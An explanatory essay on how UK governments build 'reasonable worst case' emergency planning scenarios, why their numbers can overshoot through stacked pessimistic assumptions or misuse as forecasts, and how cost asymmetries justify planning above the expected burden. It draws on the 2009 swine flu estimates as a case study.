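# Worst-case scenarios in planning for catastrophes, and why they tend toward pessimism

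## What a worst-case planning scenario is, and what would count as bias

A worst-case planning scenario is a written description of a severe emergency, with stated numbers, that a government tells hospitals, councils and companies to prepare for. It might describe a pandemic in which half the population falls ill, or a river flood that lasts two weeks in a large city. Organisations use the numbers to decide such things as how many beds they must be able to free and how to keep running with many staff absent. The UK government collects its scenarios in a National Risk Register, the public version of its internal assessment of national risks. The latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), covers 95 risks, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

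The burden of an actual emergency (the deaths, hospital admissions or losses it causes) is often far smaller than the scenario's. The planners may have exaggerated, or they may have deliberately prepared for something worse than the usual case, and the usual case came. Sometimes the event is worse than anything in the plan.

### Scenarios, forecasts and projections

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with some probability, and can be checked against events. A projection is a claim about what would happen under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions are likely to hold. A modeller who projects 100,000 deaths means that the model gives that number if a virus spreads at a certain rate and people behave in a certain way. A planning scenario is closer to an instruction to be ready for something, and whoever chooses it has to weigh both how likely the event is and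 how bad it would be to be underprepared.

People easily confuse the three, partly because the same number can appear in all of them. During the 2009–10 swine flu pandemic, British media ran sensational stories about projected deaths. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee later questioned the official term for the planning scenario, "reasonable worst case scenario". Its chair, Andrew Miller, called such scenarios "potentially misleading" in the UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011), because people take them to describe something likely.

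The wording could make the scenario sound like a forecast. Six months later the committee's chair told MPs that it was "a prediction of the worst that might realistically happen" (*Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2011). He was contrasting it with a prediction of what will happen, but he still called it a prediction. In its reply, published in Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies)*, the government admitted that "reasonable" makes the case sound like something ministers expect. They meant the worst case left after they had removed the "absurdly improbable" ones.

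A less familiar mistake is to treat a projection as a worst case. *Following the Science*, by the philosophers Bradley and Roussos, gives an example from the UK's planning for COVID-19. After officials had agreed how to ease restrictions, government modellers and the Cabinet Office together chose values for R, the average number of people each infected person infects. The resulting scenario was presented as the reasonable worst case, but it was the worst case only if R took those values, and R might well have gone higher. The confusion made the scenario too mild, which Bradley and Roussos suggest may be why real outcomes were frequently worse.

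### The UK's "reasonable worst case"

In *Science and policy in extremis*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2021) finds that the concept of a worst-case planning scenario has been prominent in British emergency planning since at least 2009. He reprints the explanation that the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers during a crisis, gave to Parliament in 2010. SAGE wrote that the concept excludes scenarios that are possible in theory but so improbable that planning for them would take a disproportionate share of resources. The scenario is instead "the worst that might realistically happen", and SAGE therefore wrote that "we would expect most pandemics to be less severe and less widespread" than the scenario. A planner who prepares for the scenario should have a high probability of coping with the hazard if it occurs.

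So SAGE told Parliament to expect less harm than the scenario describes. The definition places the scenario near, but not at, the top of the plausible range, so worse events remain possible.

Officials have rephrased the idea many times without changing it much. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2010) described its examples as realistic possibilities and "not an implausible 'worst case'". In a method paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Cabinet Office asked each department for a "challenging yet plausible manifestation" of its risk. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) gives the usual warning that its scenarios are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen".

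The Cabinet Office paper gives another reason for the concept, which is that ministers have to rank risks against each other. If one department submitted a bad flood and another a mild epidemic, the ranking would be meaningless, so every department submits a reasonable worst case. This works only if the departments mean roughly the same thing by "reasonable".

### The influenza scenario and its arithmetic

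For years the best-known British scenario was pandemic influenza. Its entry in the government's internal assessment, which is now public as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Pandemic Influenza*, describes up to half the population falling ill and up to 750,000 deaths. Two rates produce such a figure. The clinical attack rate is the share of the population that becomes ill with symptoms. The case fatality rate is the share of people with recognised illness who die of it. Multiplying both by the population gives the deaths:

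deaths = population × clinical attack rate × case fatality rate

In a population of about 60 million, an attack rate of 50% and a case fatality rate of 2.5% would mean 30 million people ill and 750,000 dead. Each rate is a planning assumption, meaning one number inside the scenario. Deaths are proportional to each rate, so halving either one would halve the deaths.

The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic* scenario, from the later 2023 edition of the register, uses the same two rates. Half the population falls ill, and 2.5% of the ill die. The total is larger, at up to 840,000 deaths, because the population has grown to about 67 million. Half of that is 33.5 million people, and 2.5% of those is just under 840,000.

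For comparison, the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman gives rough figures for the 1918 influenza pandemic, the worst on record, in *Talking about a flu pandemic worst-case scenario*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. At least 30% of the world's people caught it, and at least 2.5% of those died. In a population of 60 million, those minimums would mean 450,000 deaths. The British scenario therefore has about the same fatality rate as 1918 and a higher attack rate. The British planners wrote that they knew of no evidence linking how easily a strain spreads to how severe it is, so a virus could both spread easily and cause severe illness.

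The 750,000 figure also leaves out the effect of countermeasures, because their effectiveness against an unknown virus could not be predicted. The 2023 version likewise leaves out any change in behaviour and any success by government in slowing the spread. Planners call this an unmitigated scenario. Reading it as a forecast means assuming, among other things, that nobody will stay at home when ill.

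Two fatality rates are in common use. The infection fatality rate is the share of all infected people who die, including those who never notice they are infected, while the other rate counts only people who fall ill. Birch describes the worst case that SAGE adapted from influenza planning in early 2020, in which 80% of the population is infected, 50% of the population falls ill, and an infection fatality rate of 1% results in around 520,000 deaths. Those deaths are 1.6% of the ill, because only five in eight infected people fall ill. A reader who applied the 1% to the ill alone would get about 325,000 deaths.

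### Two probabilities

A scenario's exceedance probability is the chance that a pandemic, if one starts, will have a greater burden than the scenario's. Multiplying this by the chance that a pandemic starts in the next five years gives the chance of a pandemic worse than the scenario in that period.

UKHSA counts four influenza pandemics in the last hundred years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any five years is about 18%. If we assume, for illustration, that one influenza pandemic in ten is worse than the scenario, the five-year chance of such a pandemic is about 2%. A newspaper could truthfully report that a pandemic is fairly likely and that one could kill 750,000 people, yet leave its readers believing that 750,000 deaths are fairly likely.

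Specialists make this mistake as well. *Presenting Uncertain Information in Radiological Emergencies* (French, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes workshops in which officials from government departments and agencies worked through an imaginary radiation accident. Some participants were given probabilities of harm that applied only if a second release of radioactive material occurred, but for part of the discussion they treated these as the overall probabilities. The workshops also drew on a review of research on judgement, which reported that people who imagine a scenario in detail come to think it likelier than the evidence suggests. This effect is relevant to planning because planners need detailed scenarios.

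Sandman's explanation is that people struggle to think of something as both "horrific" and "unlikely", because the first calls for precautions and the second for not worrying. So they keep one idea and drop the other. In his experience, the organisations he advised often made a pandemic sound almost inevitable but fairly mild, and both impressions are wrong.

The published likelihoods ought to settle which probability is meant. In the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), the likelihood of a risk is the chance that the reasonable worst-case scenario itself occurs at least once in the period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two for malicious acts. It is not the chance of any event of that type. The 2026 guide has five bands:

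| Score | Chance of the scenario within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | over 25% |

Bradley and Roussos cite an earlier edition, from 2017, that required a scenario to have at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring. That is 0.005%, a fortieth of the upper limit of today's lowest band. The 2026 guide sets no numerical cut-off and instead excludes "highly unlikely extremes". Under either definition, "reasonable worst case" covers a very wide range of probabilities. A scenario with a 5% chance is a thousand times as likely as one at the old floor, and both qualify. Planners therefore can't infer a specific probability from the label, whereas an engineer who builds for the hundred-year flood knows how often the river should rise above the wall.

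The 2026 guide gives pandemics a likelihood score of 4, or 5–25%, which is hard to reconcile with the official definition of likelihood. If the chance of any influenza pandemic in five years is about 18%, then more than a quarter of influenza pandemics would have to be as bad as the severe scenario for that scenario to have even a 5% chance. Yet its fatality rate is roughly that of the 1918 pandemic, the worst on record, which falls outside the hundred years that UKHSA counted. Perhaps the assessors were allowing for other pathogens, such as coronaviruses, or think that pandemics are becoming more frequent. They may also have estimated the chance of any pandemic and used it for the severe scenario.

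Press coverage further weakens the link between a likelihood and the scenario it applies to. In June 2026 GB News ran the headline *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*. UKHSA had given a range, from 1–5% up to over 25%, for all its respiratory risks together, including measles and tuberculosis. Each likelihood applied to a described worst-case scenario.

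### Three things called pessimism

People who call a scenario pessimistic may mean that its authors set it high on purpose. Birch argues that a plan that copes with the worst plausible case should cope with milder ones. He adds that decision-makers facing uncertainty may be obliged to give extra weight to the outcomes they most need to avoid. Authors may also set the level high when running short of supplies would do more harm than having some to spare. If they want a level that only one pandemic in twenty will exceed, and they choose it correctly, the other nineteen will fall at or below it without anyone having made an error.

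They may mean instead that fewer pandemics would exceed the level than its authors believe. For example, the authors may aim for a level that one pandemic in twenty would exceed, but choose inputs that produce a level only one in five hundred would exceed. This is pessimistic bias in the proper sense, because the scenario is more extreme than its authors state or than its purpose justifies. Organisations that rely on it will pay for protection that nobody decided to buy. If the authors aimed for one in twenty but one pandemic in three would exceed their level, the scenario is biased towards optimism.

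Someone may also treat a scenario as a forecast even though its level is sound. A minister might plan policy as though the one-in-twenty case were going to happen, or a newspaper might report its toll as the expected one. The scenario doesn't need correcting in these cases, because the mistake was in how people used it.

Only miscalibration and misuse are faults, then, and a low death toll after an alarming scenario is not enough to establish either. The well-chosen level has a one-in-twenty chance of being exceeded in any one pandemic, so the probability that five in a row all stay at or below it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. For the biased level, with a one-in-five-hundred chance, the probability is about 99%. Five mild pandemics, which is more than influenza caused in the last hundred years, would therefore hardly help anyone tell a sound scenario from a badly inflated one. A single pandemic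 that exceeded the level would be much stronger evidence, because it is twenty-five times as probable if the level is sound. A proper test needs many scenarios whose authors stated beforehand how often they expected reality to be worse.

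## Why unequal costs justify planning above the expected burden

Planners who prepare for a burden that only one pandemic in twenty will exceed need a reason to choose one in twenty rather than one in five or one in a hundred. Economists calculate such a figure by comparing the cost of preparing too little with the cost of preparing too much. They call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must decide in the morning how many copies to stock, and who loses sales if there are too few but can't sell the leftovers after that day.

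### The newsvendor rule

Suppose a government is buying courses of a medicine for a pandemic that it knows is coming, but whose size it doesn't know. With made-up figures, each course costs £20 to buy and store, and a patient who needs one and can't get it suffers harm worth £200. Each unused course wastes £20, and each missing course costs £180, which is the £200 of harm minus the £20 the government saved by not buying it. The cost ratio, r, is the cost of preparing one unit too little divided by the cost of preparing one unit too much, so here it is 9.

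Now consider whether to buy one more course. Let p be the probability that the pandemic will use up all the courses bought so far. With probability p somebody needs the extra course and it saves £180, and with probability 1 − p it wastes £20. It is worth buying as long as

p × £180 > (1 − p) × £20

As the stock grows, it becomes less likely that anyone will need the next course, so p falls. The government should stop when the two sides are equal. Dividing both by £20 gives p × r = 1 − p, and therefore

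p = 1/(r + 1)

The probability that the burden stays below the stock is 1 − p, which equals r/(r + 1). With a ratio of 9, the government should buy a stock that would be large enough in nine pandemics out of ten. With a ratio of 1, when both errors cost the same, it should plan for the median burden, which half of all pandemics exceed.

The rule can also show what cost ratio a planning level implies. Planning for a level that only one pandemic in five hundred exceeds makes sense if a shortage costs 499 times as much as a surplus. Officials may believe that it does, but Parliament can then ask them to defend the number. The ratio has to use the costs to society, which may differ from the costs to the planners.

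### A worked example

If deaths in a pandemic follow a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. Most pandemics are fairly mild and a few are enormous. The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by e raised to half the squared standard deviation of the logarithm. If the median is 10,000 deaths and that standard deviation is 1.5, the mean is 10,000 × e^1.125, or about 30,800. The few enormous pandemics raise the mean so much that 77% of pandemics kill fewer people than the mean. Even a planner who prepared for the mean would therefore usually see a smaller burden.

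If the need for medicines and beds rises in proportion to deaths, we can measure preparations by the death toll they would be enough for:

| Cost ratio | Chance that the burden stays below the level | Level (deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 75% | 27,500 |
| 9 | 90% | 68,000 |
| 19 | 95% | 118,000 |
| 99 | 99% | 328,000 |

Unequal costs don't always justify planning above the mean. In this distribution, the planning level is above the mean only if the cost ratio is more than about 3.4. At a ratio of 3, it is slightly below.

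With a ratio of 19, an unbiased planner prepares for 118,000 deaths, and the actual burden is smaller 19 times in 20. The median pandemic kills about a twelfth as many people as the plan allows for. The higher level is justified even though it looks like exaggeration, because preparing for the mean instead would raise the average combined cost of shortages and surpluses by about 39%. The plan still doesn't give full protection, since the pandemics that exceed it kill about 270,000 people on average.

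People don't arrive at this rule intuitively. In experiments on the newsvendor problem, they tend to order too close to average demand, so they order too little when the cost ratio is high.

### Forecasts that are off-centre on purpose

Statisticians reached the same result by asking what single number a forecaster should give when errors in one direction cost more. The economist Granger (2001), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, first published in 1969, pointed out that the usual theory assumes costs rise with the square of the error and are the same for overestimates and underestimates. Because costs in business and economics are often lopsided, he suggested adding a constant to the forecast.

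Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction under Asymmetric Loss*, worked out the best forecast when each unit of error costs *a* if the forecast is too low and *b* if it is too high. The outcome should fall below this forecast with probability a/(a + b). With r = a/b, this is r/(r + 1), the newsvendor rule, and it holds for any continuous distribution.

They also showed that Granger's constant is only a rough correction, because the right margin depends on how uncertain the forecaster is. If outcomes follow a bell curve and the ratio is 19, the best forecast is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, so doubling the standard deviation doubles the margin. When uncertainty is low enough, a forecaster does better using the mean than adding a constant margin that suits average conditions.

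If evidence gathered during a pandemic leaves the median in the example at 10,000 but cuts the standard deviation of the logarithm from 1.5 to 0.5, the 95th percentile drops from 118,000 to about 23,000. A scenario that was correct before the pandemic would then be far too high.

Statisticians call this deliberate margin a "bias", but it isn't a fault. Authors who add one should state the costs that justify it and the distribution they took it from. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, concluded that forecasters generally need to supply the whole distribution, because the mean is the best forecast only in a very limited class of situations. A hospital that might run out of oxygen has a much higher cost ratio than an office that might be short of staff. If both receive the same planning scenario, at least one is probably preparing for the wrong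 level.

### Where the rule fails

The derivation assumes that the tenth missing course does as much harm as the first. Ghosh and Mukhoti (2021), in *Non-parametric generalised newsvendor model*, give chemotherapy as a counterexample, since a drug missing on the scheduled day interrupts the whole cycle of treatment. Surpluses can also cost more than the purchase price, because disposing of unused drugs can be hazardous. They study costs that grow as a power of the error. With such costs, the best level depends on the size of a shortage as well as its probability, so rare, enormous pandemics count for more. In the lognormal example, if both costs grow with the square of the error and the ratio stays at 9, the best level rises from 68,000 to about 100,000. Sometimes the adjustment lowers the best level instead, for example when there are no nurses to run extra ventilators.

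The rule also assumes that preparations meet the need without changing it, which is true of hospital beds but not of vaccines, because vaccines reduce the number of people who fall ill. And it assumes that a surplus only wastes money, but a strategy that suits only the worst case can do harm in a mild one.

The money could also have reduced some other risk. Suppose the £20 for a course of medicine would have prevented £60 of flood damage. An unneeded course then costs £60 instead of £20, so another course is worth buying only while p × £200 is more than £60. The government should stop when p falls to 30%, which lowers the best level from 68,000 to about 22,000, well below the mean.

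*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) analyses how to divide a fixed supply between places. If a shortage is equally harmful everywhere, the best division makes the probability of running short as equal as possible across places. In the paper's example, two places have forecasts of the same shape, with average needs of 1 and 4 units. Five units should be split 1 and 4, which leaves each place with a 37% chance of running short. Ten units should be split 2 and 8, which cuts the chance to 14%.

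Doubling both forecasts leaves the best split unchanged, so nobody loses when the government divides a fixed stock if every place exaggerates by the same factor. But a government that is deciding how much to buy would buy twice as much as it needs if every forecast were doubled. If only one place exaggerates, it takes supplies from the other. The same would happen between hazards that compete for one budget. Gerding and colleagues scored real forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States by the avoidable shortages each would have caused. This ranking could differ substantially from a ranking by a standard measure of accuracy, so the most accurate forecast isn't necessarily the most useful for dividing supplies.

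The best level to plan for is lower still when stock can expire. The newspaper seller has customers every day, whereas medicines may expire before any pandemic arrives. If the medicine keeps for five years, there is about an 18% chance of an influenza pandemic in that time. The chance that anyone uses the last course is then 18% of p, so the government should stop buying when 0.18 × p × £200 equals £20. That happens when p is about 56%, which corresponds to a level of about 8,000 deaths, less than the median pandemic. To justify the 90th percentile again, the harm from a missing course would have to be about £1,100 rather than £200. A cost ratio that assumes a pandemic is certain therefore can't by itself justify a large perishable stockpile.

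Need also changes during a pandemic. *Pandemic risk management* (2020) models a stockpile of ventilators for a pandemic that grows and then dies down. Because many ventilators stand idle later, the best initial stockpile is smaller unless a shortage costs more than a surplus. In that case, a larger surplus at the end is worth accepting to reduce the shortage at the start.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

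All these calculations need a probability distribution, and four pandemics in a century are too few to estimate one reliably. Ghosh and Mukhoti cite Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on a seller who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf chooses the order that does best against the least favourable distribution with that mean and variance. For the lognormal example and a ratio of 9, his formula gives about 150,000, more than twice the level a planner who knew the distribution would choose.

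Planners may not even be able to assign probabilities to the outcomes they can list, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight. One response is maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, repeats an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone following maximin would choose B.

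Gardiner defends maximin only under conditions he takes from John Rawls: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and finds the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic. Without a limit like this, a pandemic planner cannot use maximin, because someone can always describe a worse pandemic. The word "reasonable" serves the same purpose in the UK's "reasonable worst case".

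Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, developed a less extreme version. They begin with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg, in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability can explain this, because red and black in the second urn would both have to be less likely than 50%. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider a set of possible probabilities, work out each bet's expected value under every probability in the set, and judge the bet by the lowest result. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if following this procedure. One axiom is that someone who likes two bets equally never likes a mixture of them less, since a mixture can act as a hedge.

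Suppose planners can't tell whether the median pandemic kills 10,000 or 20,000 people, but accept the rest of the lognormal example and a cost ratio of 9. For each planning level, they would calculate the expected cost under both distributions and keep the higher one, then choose the level where that cost is lowest. That level is about 137,000 deaths, the 90th percentile of the more severe distribution. The planners are pessimistic about which distribution is true, but they still use the probabilities within it. The result depends heavily on which distributions they include. Adding one with a median of 200,000 would raise the level tenfold, however weak the evidence for it.

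In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein found maximin appealing whenever probabilities are unknown, but in *Maximin* (2020) he called it a "terrible idea" for regulation, with some exceptions. The 2024 essay reviews the objections to maximin, including that Rawls's conditions make the argument for it trivial, since anyone would remove a possible catastrophe if doing so cost almost nothing. But real precautions are expensive. Removing the worst case for every pandemic risk might require people to stay at home indefinitely.

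Sunstein replies that planners can often compare the stakes without knowing the probabilities, by asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternative and what they would give up to avoid it. He imagines one option with outcomes between −5 and 10 and another with outcomes between −6 and 15. A planner following maximin would choose the first, which is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it hardly matters.

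Many economists have objected that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. They point to cases in which it rejects a near-certain fortune because of a one-in-a-million disaster. Sunstein thinks this objection doesn't apply, because the cases include probabilities that the chooser is supposed to lack. Others, such as Milton Friedman, denied that anyone lacks them, since people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers, but those choices don't show that the dogs know the real odds.

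He gives more weight to the objection that complete ignorance is rare. Regulators can often say at least that a risk lies between, say, 1% and 5%. He also describes a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many lesser but still very bad hazards, some of them 90% likely. If the society follows maximin, it may spend everything on the catastrophes and have nothing left for the likely hazards.

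These last two objections seem strong for influenza. Planners know roughly how often pandemics come and how severe the one in 1918 was, so they can set rough limits on the probabilities and don't need plain maximin. The case for maximin is better where there is no such record. Sunstein doubts, for instance, that anyone has a basis for choosing between 10% and 60% as the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within fifty years. He accepts strong precautions against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting for more evidence would be imprudent, even if the precautions later prove excessive. But he warns that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary benefits.

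## How the numbers in a scenario become more extreme than intended

Planners who have chosen a sensible level of severity, such as the burden that one pandemic in twenty will exceed, can still overshoot it when they work out the numbers. They usually calculate a death toll by multiplying an attack rate, a fatality rate and perhaps other inputs. If they pick a pessimistic value for every input, the product is more extreme than any of the inputs. Risk analysts call this problem stacked assumptions, or compounding conservatism.

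### Stacked assumptions

Suppose one pandemic in twenty has a higher attack rate than the planners assume, and one in twenty has a higher fatality rate. If the two rates are unrelated, only one pandemic in 400 is worse than the scenario on both counts. Other pandemics can still kill more people than in the scenario, because a very high fatality rate can make up for a moderate attack rate, but far fewer than one in twenty do.

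If the inputs follow lognormal distributions, we can calculate how often. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its inputs, and here each of those logarithms follows a bell curve. Take n independent inputs whose logarithms all have the same standard deviation, s. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so a planner who sets every input at its 95th percentile ends up n × 1.645 × s above the median of the sum. But the standard deviation of the sum is only √n × s, because a high value of one input usually comes with ordinary values of the others. Dividing gives the number of standard deviations between the median and the planner's figure:

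z = (n × 1.645 × s) / (√n × s) = 1.645 × √n

| Inputs at their 95th percentile | z | Percentile of the product | Chance that reality is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 99.0% | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 99.8% | 1 in 460 |
| 5 | 3.68 | 99.99% | 1 in 8,500 |

The pandemic death toll in the earlier example had a median of 10,000 and a log standard deviation of 1.5, which put its 95th percentile at about 118,000. Suppose this toll is the product of three equally uncertain inputs. Each has a log standard deviation of 1.5/√3, or 0.87, and a 95th percentile about 4.16 times its median. A planner who multiplies the three 95th percentiles gets 10,000 × 4.16³, or about 718,000 deaths, which is six times the intended level. That figure would be justified only if a shortage were about 455 times as bad as a surplus, but the planner believed the ratio was 19. To get the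 intended 118,000, the planner would need to set each input at about its 83rd percentile.

*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) gives a simpler version without percentiles. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and assessors use twice the expected value of each, their estimate is 2⁵, or 32, times the expected risk. This can happen without anyone intending it, because each choice may look prudent to the person who makes it.

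The effect is smaller when one input is much more uncertain than the rest. If two inputs have log standard deviations of 1.44 and 0.42, their product also has a log standard deviation of 1.5, but setting both inputs at their 95th percentile puts the product only at its 98th, because the second input adds little to the uncertainty.

Correlation between the inputs shrinks the effect too. If each pair of logarithms has correlation ρ, the formula becomes

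z = 1.645 × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With three inputs and a correlation of 0.5, z is about 2.0, and one pandemic in 45 is worse than the stacked figure. That figure is still 718,000, but the true 95th percentile rises to about 328,000 because the inputs now tend to be bad together. If the inputs always rise and fall together, ρ is 1 and stacking gives exactly the right answer. Some positive correlation is plausible in a pandemic, because when a great many people fall ill at once, hospitals can't treat them all and the fatality rate goes up. If the correlation is negative, stacking overstates the 95th percentile by even more than it does when the inputs are independent.

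### The official warning about the influenza figures

UK officials warned of this problem in their assessment of the influenza scenario, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released. They wrote that combining the high-end figures to get 750,000 deaths "can be misleading", because a pandemic is unlikely to have both a high-end illness rate and a high-end death rate. They kept the figure for national planning because the government's advisory group on pandemic modelling had recommended it.

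Officials told local planners to prepare for up to 300,000 additional deaths across the UK over 15 weeks, fewer than the scenario's 50% attack rate and 2.5% fatality rate would produce together. In a population of 60 million, a 50% attack rate would cause that many deaths with a fatality rate of 1%, as would a 2.5% fatality rate with an attack rate of 20%, so only one of the two rates has to be extreme. The officials chose the lower figure because the combination of a very high attack rate with a severe disease was "relatively (but unquantifiably) improbable", and because local services could only expand so far.

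Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, led the official review of the response to swine flu. In *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, Hine (2010) reported that a Home Office survey in May 2009 had found gaps in English and Welsh regions' plans for managing 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths. These gaps would grow as the number approached 750,000. She thought it unsatisfactory for a national plan to imply that services could cope with many more deaths than they were equipped to handle.

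The assessment also overstates the scenario's likelihood, a mistake that stacking makes easy. The officials put it at about 1 in 20 over five years because one of the four influenza pandemics in the past hundred years, that of 1918, had a similarly high fatality rate. But that is the likelihood of the fatality rate alone. The scenario also requires half the population to fall ill, and the officials had just called that combination improbable. If one in four pandemics with such a fatality rate also made half the population ill, the likelihood would be about 1 in 80. The officials estimated that the 1918 pandemic killed 200,000 to 250,000 people in the UK, when the population was smaller.

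The officials thought a pandemic could kill more than 750,000 people. They described a less likely one that would kill millions, with a fatality rate above 10%, as some strains of bird flu have in people. They put its likelihood at no more than 1 in 200 over five years.

### The 2009 swine flu figure

In July 2009, less than three months after the first British cases of swine flu, the government issued a reasonable worst case for the new virus. It assumed that 30% of the population would fall ill and that 0.35% of those people would die. In a population of about 62 million, that is 65,000 deaths.

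The figure of 65,000 deaths came from a grid of attack rates and fatality rates, and was the result for the highest of each. Walsh (2009), the BBC's medical correspondent, published the grid in *Time for concern, not panic* the day after the briefing. At a fatality rate of 0.1%, it showed 3,100 deaths if 5% of people fell ill, 6,200 if 10% did and 19,000 if 30% did.

The government lowered the worst case twice that autumn. Dalton, who directed the health service's flu preparations, wrote that in September it kept the attack rate at 30% but cut the fatality rate to 0.1%. CIDRAP's *H1N1 Flu Breaking News* (2009) relayed a newspaper report that the new range was 3,000 to 19,000 deaths, which matches a row of the grid that Walsh had printed in July. In October officials also cut the attack rate. The UK government's *Swine Flu Guidance for Planners* (2009) set it at 12% for the rest of the flu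 season, with up to 1,000 further deaths. HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, reported that the rate for children was cut from 50% to 30%.

By 18 March 2010, officials had recorded 457 deaths.

| | Share falling ill | Fatality rate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July worst case | 30% | 0.35% | 65,000 |
| 3 September worst case | 30% | 0.1% | 19,000 |
| 22 October worst case | 12% | 0.013% (implied) | 1,000 more |
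| Outcome | about 3% (implied) | 0.026% | 457 |

The fatality rate in the last row comes from *Mortality from pandemic A/H1N1 2009 influenza in England* (Donaldson, Rutter and colleagues, 2009). Hospitals and family doctors had to report every suspected death, and a team of physicians then contacted the senior doctor responsible for each patient. The team confirmed 138 deaths up to 8 November. Health officials estimated that 540,000 people in England had been ill with the virus over the same period (range 240,000 to 1.1 million). The central estimate of the fatality rate was 0.026%, with a range of 0.011% to 0.066%. If the central rate held for the whole UK and the whole pandemic, 457 deaths would mean that about 1.8 million people had been ill, or roughly 3% of the population.

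The July worst case was 142 times the recorded toll because it multiplied two overestimates, a fatality rate about 13 times the measured one and an attack rate about 11 times the implied one.

Some of the people Hine interviewed told her it was inappropriate to use the most pessimistic case for every parameter, because this made the chance of the event they were planning for "vanishingly small". Hine found that nobody had argued persuasively for other scenarios at the time, although several important figures had private doubts. She did not recommend a method, but asked the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and the health departments to set up a working group to review the existing one.

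The interviewees were right in principle, but stacking probably explains only a modest part of the gap. Setting two independent inputs at their 95th percentiles can turn a one-in-twenty level into a one-in-a-hundred level at most, and the shift is smaller if the fatality rate is much more uncertain than the other input. It can't make a good estimate 142 times too high. The size of the gap also doesn't show that the July level was wrong. In the lognormal example, the 95th percentile is about 139 times the 5th, so a sound scenario followed by an unusually mild pandemic could produce a similar ratio.

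By July, though, planners already knew that most patients recovered quickly, so they should have been less uncertain about the death toll than before the virus appeared. But they had to estimate its severity from data that made it look much worse than it was.

The October revision's worst case of 1,000 deaths was far closer to the outcome, at about three times the roughly 320 deaths that officials recorded after the end of that month. Its implied fatality rate of 0.013% was half the central estimate that Donaldson and colleagues published in December. Intentionally or not, the revision no longer combined a high attack rate with a high fatality rate.

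### Severity estimates from early data

Early in a pandemic, the counts of deaths and cases can both be badly wrong, so the obvious way to estimate the fatality rate, dividing deaths so far by cases so far, can be unreliable.

Laboratories mostly test people who are ill enough to seek help. If 1,000 people fall ill, 100 get tested and one dies, the laboratory figures give a fatality rate of 1%, although the true rate is 0.1%. British scientists knew this in 2009, when *Swine Flu*, a scientific briefing, reported that just over 0.4% of laboratory-confirmed cases worldwide had died and called this a likely overestimate because many cases had gone uncounted. Donaldson and colleagues found that most estimates of this kind were between 0.1% and 0.9%, or about 4 to 35 times their own estimate. The 0.35% in the July scenario is well inside that range.

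Early estimates of a pandemic's fatality rate are most exaggerated when the disease is mild, because more infected people stay at home or never notice that they are infected, and so are not counted. When the disease is severe, more of them go to hospital, where doctors count them. According to Hine, many infected people had no symptoms and escaped surveillance, and many others were already immune, which made both the attack rate and the fatality rate very hard to calculate. Testing a sample of the population for antibodies would reveal the missing infections, and Hine recommended that the chief medical officers look into it.

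The delay between falling ill and dying, by contrast, makes the estimate too low. Suppose the number of cases doubles every week and people who die do so two weeks after their symptoms begin. The deaths so far then come from the cases of two weeks ago, which were a quarter of today's total, so dividing deaths by cases gives a quarter of the true rate. As the epidemic slows, the ratio rises, and the virus seems to be getting more dangerous when it isn't. In research described in Imperial College London's *Flu mortality formula is potentially misleading, say scientists* (2009), Tini Garske and others warned health planners about both errors the day before the government issued the 65,000 figure.

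Garske's team added that doctors may not attribute a death to influenza, since the infection can bring on a heart attack. The English data support this. Donaldson and colleagues examined the 127 death certificates available for their confirmed cases and found that the standard rules for mortality statistics would have classed only 49 of the deaths as influenza. The recorded toll of 457 is probably too low for the same reason. But even if the true number were five times higher, the July worst case would still have been 28 times that number.

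In 2009 the missing cases mattered much more than the delay. Donaldson and colleagues allowed two weeks between illness and death and estimated 26 deaths per 100,000 cases. Allowing one week would have lowered the estimate to 22, and allowing four would have raised it to 34. But when a virus is severe, testing is thorough and cases are growing fast, the delay could matter more, and a scenario based on early data would then be too mild.

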